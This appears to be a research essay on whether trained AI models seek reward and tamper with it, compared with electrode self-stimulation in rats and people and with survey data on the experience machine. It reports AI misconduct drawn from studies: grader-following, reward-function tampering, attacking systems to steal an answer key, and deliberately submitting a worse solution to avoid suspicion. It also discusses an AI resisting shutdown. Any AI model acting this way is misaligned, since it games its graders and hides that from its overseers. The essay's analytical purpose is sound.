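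Højmark and colleagues think that prompts give unreliable results because models recognise the stated conflict as a test. One model passed by following the user, but it did so because it reasoned that graders would reward this, which is the motive the test was meant to detect. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had undergone safety training, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a one-line label that tends to make models consider whether they are being tested, GPT-5.5 disfavoured the grader by 9 and 5 points in the same comparisons.

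The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, so it would respond less to any preference stated in a prompt. Training on documents avoids some of these problems because the prompt contains no obvious conflict. This approach may stop working if future models can detect implanted beliefs.

### A means or an end

We can't tell from even a large grader gap why a model follows its grader. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may be a schemer in Mallen's sense, which seeks approval to protect some other goal. Both follow the grader when one is present, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers.

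Whether a capable model would stimulate its own reward signal depends partly on why it seeks high scores. A model that values high scores for their own sake achieves its goal by securing them. A model that uses approval to protect another goal has no reason to keep seeking approval once its developers can no longer change it, so it might ignore an unguarded reward counter.

Researchers could try to separate the two motives with a similar experiment that changes whether a model believes the grader's verdict has later consequences, rather than what it believes the grader rewards. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep seeking it even when it believes the verdict affects nothing else, while a model protecting another goal should stop.

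### What models learn from rewarded cheating

Training that rewards cheating on tasks can also make a model more attentive to its grader in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks with flawed scoring. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to this training.

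The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the results suggest that the models had acquired a general tendency to seek what graders reward, not just a few habits. But the experiment measured how the models acted on their beliefs, and it gave them no way to set their own reward.

Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in situations unlike its training. Developers can partly remedy this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting. The model is then less likely to learn to defy its developers to earn reward, although it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

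In a larger experiment, Anthropic has since deliberately trained a model about the size of Claude Opus, one of its larger models, on 80 production training environments it knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it also attacked other computer systems to obtain an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It expressed a strong desire in its written reasoning to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and no harmful way to earn reward.

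This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can lead a language model towards reward tampering. Changing the reward function is tampering, whereas stealing an answer key is very serious specification gaming, because it leaves the scoring process intact. Anthropic's researchers found no sign that Hacker-Opus had a goal of self-preservation or sought reward beyond the current episode. In this respect it resembles the reward-seekers Mallen describes, which seek reward only within a single episode. It showed none of the guarding that the theory predicts for a long-horizon reward maximiser.

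### Is the tendency rising in newer models?

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. That effect doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

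*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment that altered a model's internal activity to make it act either more or less as if an automated process would grade its work. Steering the model towards automated grading made its behaviour less aligned with its developers' intentions. On 100 programming tasks, however, the researchers found no significant difference in performance between steering towards grading and steering away from it. This suggests that attention to a grader may not be necessary for good work, at least on tasks of that kind.

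Measurements of cheating are mixed. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, on one test set-up, detected cheating at a higher rate than it had for any other public model. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report, describes forms of cheating not seen in earlier models. In one case, a model repeatedly measured unchanged code to get a lucky result.

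More recently, however, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. Both can be true because developers can reduce cheating through hard work even as the problem gets harder.

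A fall in cheating also doesn't show that models care less about their graders. If developers detect and penalise more cheating, a reward-seeker has good reason to stop, just as the late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's reports, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Better supervision can make a reward-seeker behave well, but it can also teach it to hide what it does.

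To find out whether capability itself increases reward-seeking, researchers would have to compare models that differ in ability but had similar training. The o3 checkpoints don't provide this comparison, because the later ones were more capable and also had more reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of different sizes the same way, but they measured specification gaming, which persisted at every size, rather than reward-seeking.

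### How Turner's prediction has fared

Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results don't refute this, although they come from an ordinary training run. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left its task unfinished. It therefore put the expected reward ahead of the task, but it didn't try to influence the reward signal. The tests of programming style didn't force a choice between the two, because the model could finish its program either way. The o3 checkpoints put the grader's preferences above those of users and developers, which is a weaker tendency than the one Turner describes.

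The summarising models that graded themselves produced their own reward, but they never faced a clear choice between reward and the task. They may have learned only that high grades lead to reinforcement, in a set-up built to reward high grades.

Hacker-Opus is the more serious challenge to Turner's prediction. It was willing to tamper with its reward, and it learned from environments that Anthropic had made for real training. But Anthropic selected those environments because they were vulnerable, so whether this counts as ordinary training is debatable. Turner also requires a consistent preference for reward over completing the task, and a willingness to tamper in some tests doesn't establish one. The prediction hasn't clearly failed, but it looks less likely to hold than when Turner made it in 2025.

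His second prediction, that any such behaviour would come from stereotypes about AI, has some support. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discuss Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but contain no examples of it. Some texts made the models cheat more, and others made them cheat less. The results are preliminary and don't show whether reward-seeking would also arise in a model that had never read such texts.

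No language model in these experiments gave up its tasks for endless self-reward. Llama came closest, since it awarded itself nearly full marks while its summaries remained poor. But it received one reward per answer and then moved on to the next article, so it had no way to prolong or protect its reward. The models in the boat race kept repeating one rewarding action, but they were exploiting a badly chosen rule, and their reward signal was accurate.

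Because of how developers train language models, the models are unlikely to stimulate their reward signal endlessly in tests where they can influence their reward. A model usually gets its score at the end of an episode, and once it has full marks it can't collect any more. To see whether a capable model would keep going indefinitely or stop and do something else, researchers would need a model that pursues reward and a set-up in which it can keep producing more.

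## What do animals and people show?

The language models in these experiments could not keep producing reward for themselves, but a rat with an electrode in its brain can, and some rats have pressed a lever for more than a day to get electric current. A popular account of the rat experiments is partly wrong, and two opposing arguments rely on it. One is that more developed minds resist self-stimulation, since most people avoid the most addictive drugs. The other is that any reward-seeking agent will do what the rats did.

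### Rats at the pedal

James Olds and Peter Milner, of McGill University, discovered the effect in 1953 and published it in 1954. They noticed that rats preferred to return to the part of their enclosure where they had received a current to the septal area, in the forebrain. They then found that rats would learn to press a lever to get the current. In the popular version of the story, which Yampolskiy repeats, the rats then lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water, and died early.

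*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box in which each press of a pedal sent a current to a rat's brain for up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that, so Olds took 200 or more presses an hour as a sign of reward. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, while stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on their motivation. Where rats sought the current, how often they pressed depended heavily on the site.

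| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Rear of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The electrode's location mattered even more when rats had access to the pedal all day. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day. Given 24 hours, it pressed only about 1,000 times in total, compared with more than 48,000 at the first rat's rate. Rats probably don't differ enough in planning ability to explain a gap of that size.

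Hunger could still affect rats that were stimulating their own brains. With electrodes at some brain sites, hungry rats pressed the pedal more than well-fed ones, and at one level of current a rat pressed three times as often when it was hungry. But when Olds made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, well-fed rats endured more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

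Rats did starve in some later experiments, in which researchers offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day. The rats couldn't press the pedal for stimulation first and eat later, because both became unavailable at the same time. These experiments show that rats will give up food they badly need for stimulation, but not that they would starve if both were available all day.

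In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers stimulated rats for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The researchers conclude that this refutes the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because the researchers delivered the current and the rats never had to choose between it and food. The experiment does show that the current doesn't destroy a rat's appetite.

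*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of this research, describes macaques that reportedly held on so tightly to a device stimulating the same tract that the experimenter couldn't pull it away. A mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear. The account is unpublished and second-hand, but if accurate, it counts against the idea that resistance grows with intelligence, because macaques are presumably better planners than rats.

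### Wanting and liking

It is unclear whether the rats pressed because the current felt good. Olds called the sites "pleasure centers" in 1956, but in his last publication he left open whether they produced pleasure.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes "wanting", an urge towards a reward that depends on brain systems involving dopamine, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. The two usually occur together, but they can occur separately. For example, under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine will work for doses too weak for them to feel.

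Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found a similar split in rats in 1991. Rats react with different mouth movements to sweet and bitter tastes, so researchers can use these movements to measure liking. Stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more signs of liking sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads as though it tasted bitter.

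If the current acts directly on wanting, a rat may press because the last pulse created an urge for the next. An artificial agent would have no such urge unless its design or training produced one, which would weaken the analogy with a reward maximiser. But a momentary urge can't be the whole explanation. Olds put hungry rats in a maze with a pedal at the end and timed their first run each day, before they had received any current that day. The average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, so the rats had learned where to get stimulation and went straight there.

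### People with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons that controlled electrodes in their brains. His report on two of them, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concludes that patients will stimulate some regions very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who had a stimulator for seventeen weeks. The button he used most made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. That button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it.

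Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with suicidal depression and epilepsy. Heath also wanted to change B-19's sexual orientation, which doctors now regard as unethical. B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Moan and Heath (1972) write in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he reported pleasure and euphoria, but Heath never quoted him calling the stimulation pleasurable. The stimulation also made him want sex more instead of replacing it, which wanting explains better than liking does.

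The clearest case of compulsive use is that of a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) concludes from her case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. The current produced erotic sensations but no orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and later had frequent attacks of anxiety. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

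At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. She evidently saw the harm and tried to guard against it, but this wasn't enough. She also tampered with the device to make the current stronger, so she used her intelligence to increase the stimulation as well as to try to stop it.

Other patients have reported new desires but no pleasure from electrical stimulation of the brain itself. When doctors treating depression stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But one man said he had never seen Cologne Cathedral, and he went there the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again.

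### Would people connect to an experience machine?

Few people will ever have such an electrode, so people arguing about human restraint often cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would replace a person's whole experience of the world with a more pleasant one. This makes it more like Ring and Orseau's delusion box than a rat's pedal. Most people say they would refuse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites one survey in which 84% of participants preferred reality and another, with a shorter description of the machine, in which 71% did.

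Philosophers have often taken such refusals to show that people value real experiences above pleasant ones. Weijers (2011) argues instead that people refuse mainly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. To separate the two explanations, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already connected to a machine and could either stay or return to their real life. When he told them nothing about that real life, nearly half chose to stay.

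In one survey, 84% of participants refused the machine and only 16% chose it. If people compared only the merits of the two lives, it shouldn't matter much which one they were already living. The surveys used different participants and wording, so the gap between their results is only a rough measure of status quo bias. But that bias can't explain why slightly more than half of De Brigard's participants gave up a familiar life for an unknown real one.

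People's preference for their present life may not be irrational either. *Experience machine experiments* (Weijers, 2018) discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people sensibly want to keep their existing relationships. If he is right, some of what looks like bias comes from wanting something other than pleasure.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, finds that earlier alternatives to Nozick's scenario also suffer from status quo bias, and tests one meant to avoid it. Wording clearly affects people's answers. When 140 Americans were told to ignore the effects on family and society and to assume that the machine always worked, 42% thought it best to accept. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and presents evidence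 that professional philosophers aren't immune to such biases.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that results from several versions of the thought experiment show no widespread intuition against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, disputes how De Brigard and Weijers use their results. At most, the surveys suggest that many people value something besides their own experience, but fewer than the headline figure of 84%.

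### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The popular comparison is between rats that have already felt the current and people who have never tried it. The people also have work, friends and other pleasures, while a rat in a bare box has little else to do. And the survey participants only answered a question about an imaginary machine, whereas the rats get the current as soon as they press a pedal.

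People with electrodes are a closer match for the rats, and comparing the two makes the contrast between the species much weaker. Some patients used their devices compulsively, and some rats soon slowed down. But the patients were ill, and their electrodes were in various places. None of these experiments isolated the effect of planning ability, which would require comparing individuals who plan more or less well while keeping the electrode site, current, access and alternatives the same.

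People also show less restraint than the analogy implies. Yampolskiy counts using nicotine, alcohol and caffeine as ways of stimulating one's own reward system and, on a looser definition, also counts counterfeiting money and cheating in exams.

### Why people hold back, and whether an AI would

Many people do resist strong temptations, for reasons that may or may not apply to an AI. One is that they have goals other than pleasure. Tomasik represents a person's goals as a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for their own happiness, 0.5 for each child's and 0.3 for a spouse's. Suppose an experience machine would make a mother 10 points happier, but her absence would cost her husband and each of her two children 8 points. The total change is

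10 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4,

so she refuses. An AI that had acquired goals about the world could refuse for the same reason, provided that it judged the plan by its present goals, as Tomasik argues. An AI that wanted only reward would have nothing to put on the other side of the sum.

People also foresee harm to their health, their work or, as in Turner's and Byrnes's accounts, their values. An AI could foresee these harms too, but only a loss of reward would count as harm to a reward maximiser. It might also avoid the physical damage that deters people, since a high reward doesn't make software ill.

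People can't easily stimulate their own reward signals, even if they want to. Reaching the relevant parts of the brain takes a surgeon, and Tomasik points out that people can't simply choose their beliefs. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach. An AI's reward is a number in a computer, so its protection depends on how well its designers secure that computer. This protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Yampolskiy expects a hidden or hardwired reward function to work for early systems but probably to fail against a superintelligent one, which might break the security, get help from a third party or influence its designers.

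Laws and disapproval discourage drug use, and people could similarly discourage an AI from tampering with its reward signal by threatening to shut it down if they caught it. As with the robot at the button, this threat works only until the AI can stop people from carrying it out. A very capable AI might be able to overpower everyone who objects, which a person with an addiction can rarely do.

Evolution may have made people less vulnerable. An animal that cares more about a drug than about food or mates leaves fewer offspring, so if the drug is common enough, Tomasik expects later generations to find it less rewarding. He gives a similar explanation for boredom and for the declining pleasure of each extra helping, since an animal without them might exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. These defences don't always work. The rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus,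 whose ancestors had never experienced such stimulation, showed no sign of having had enough.

An AI doesn't inherit any of this. Its designers could build in something like satiation, as Metoyer did with a capped reward, or discard models that tamper, which would be a form of selection. But developers can discard only the models they catch, whereas an animal that neglects food is less likely to survive and reproduce whether or not anyone notices.
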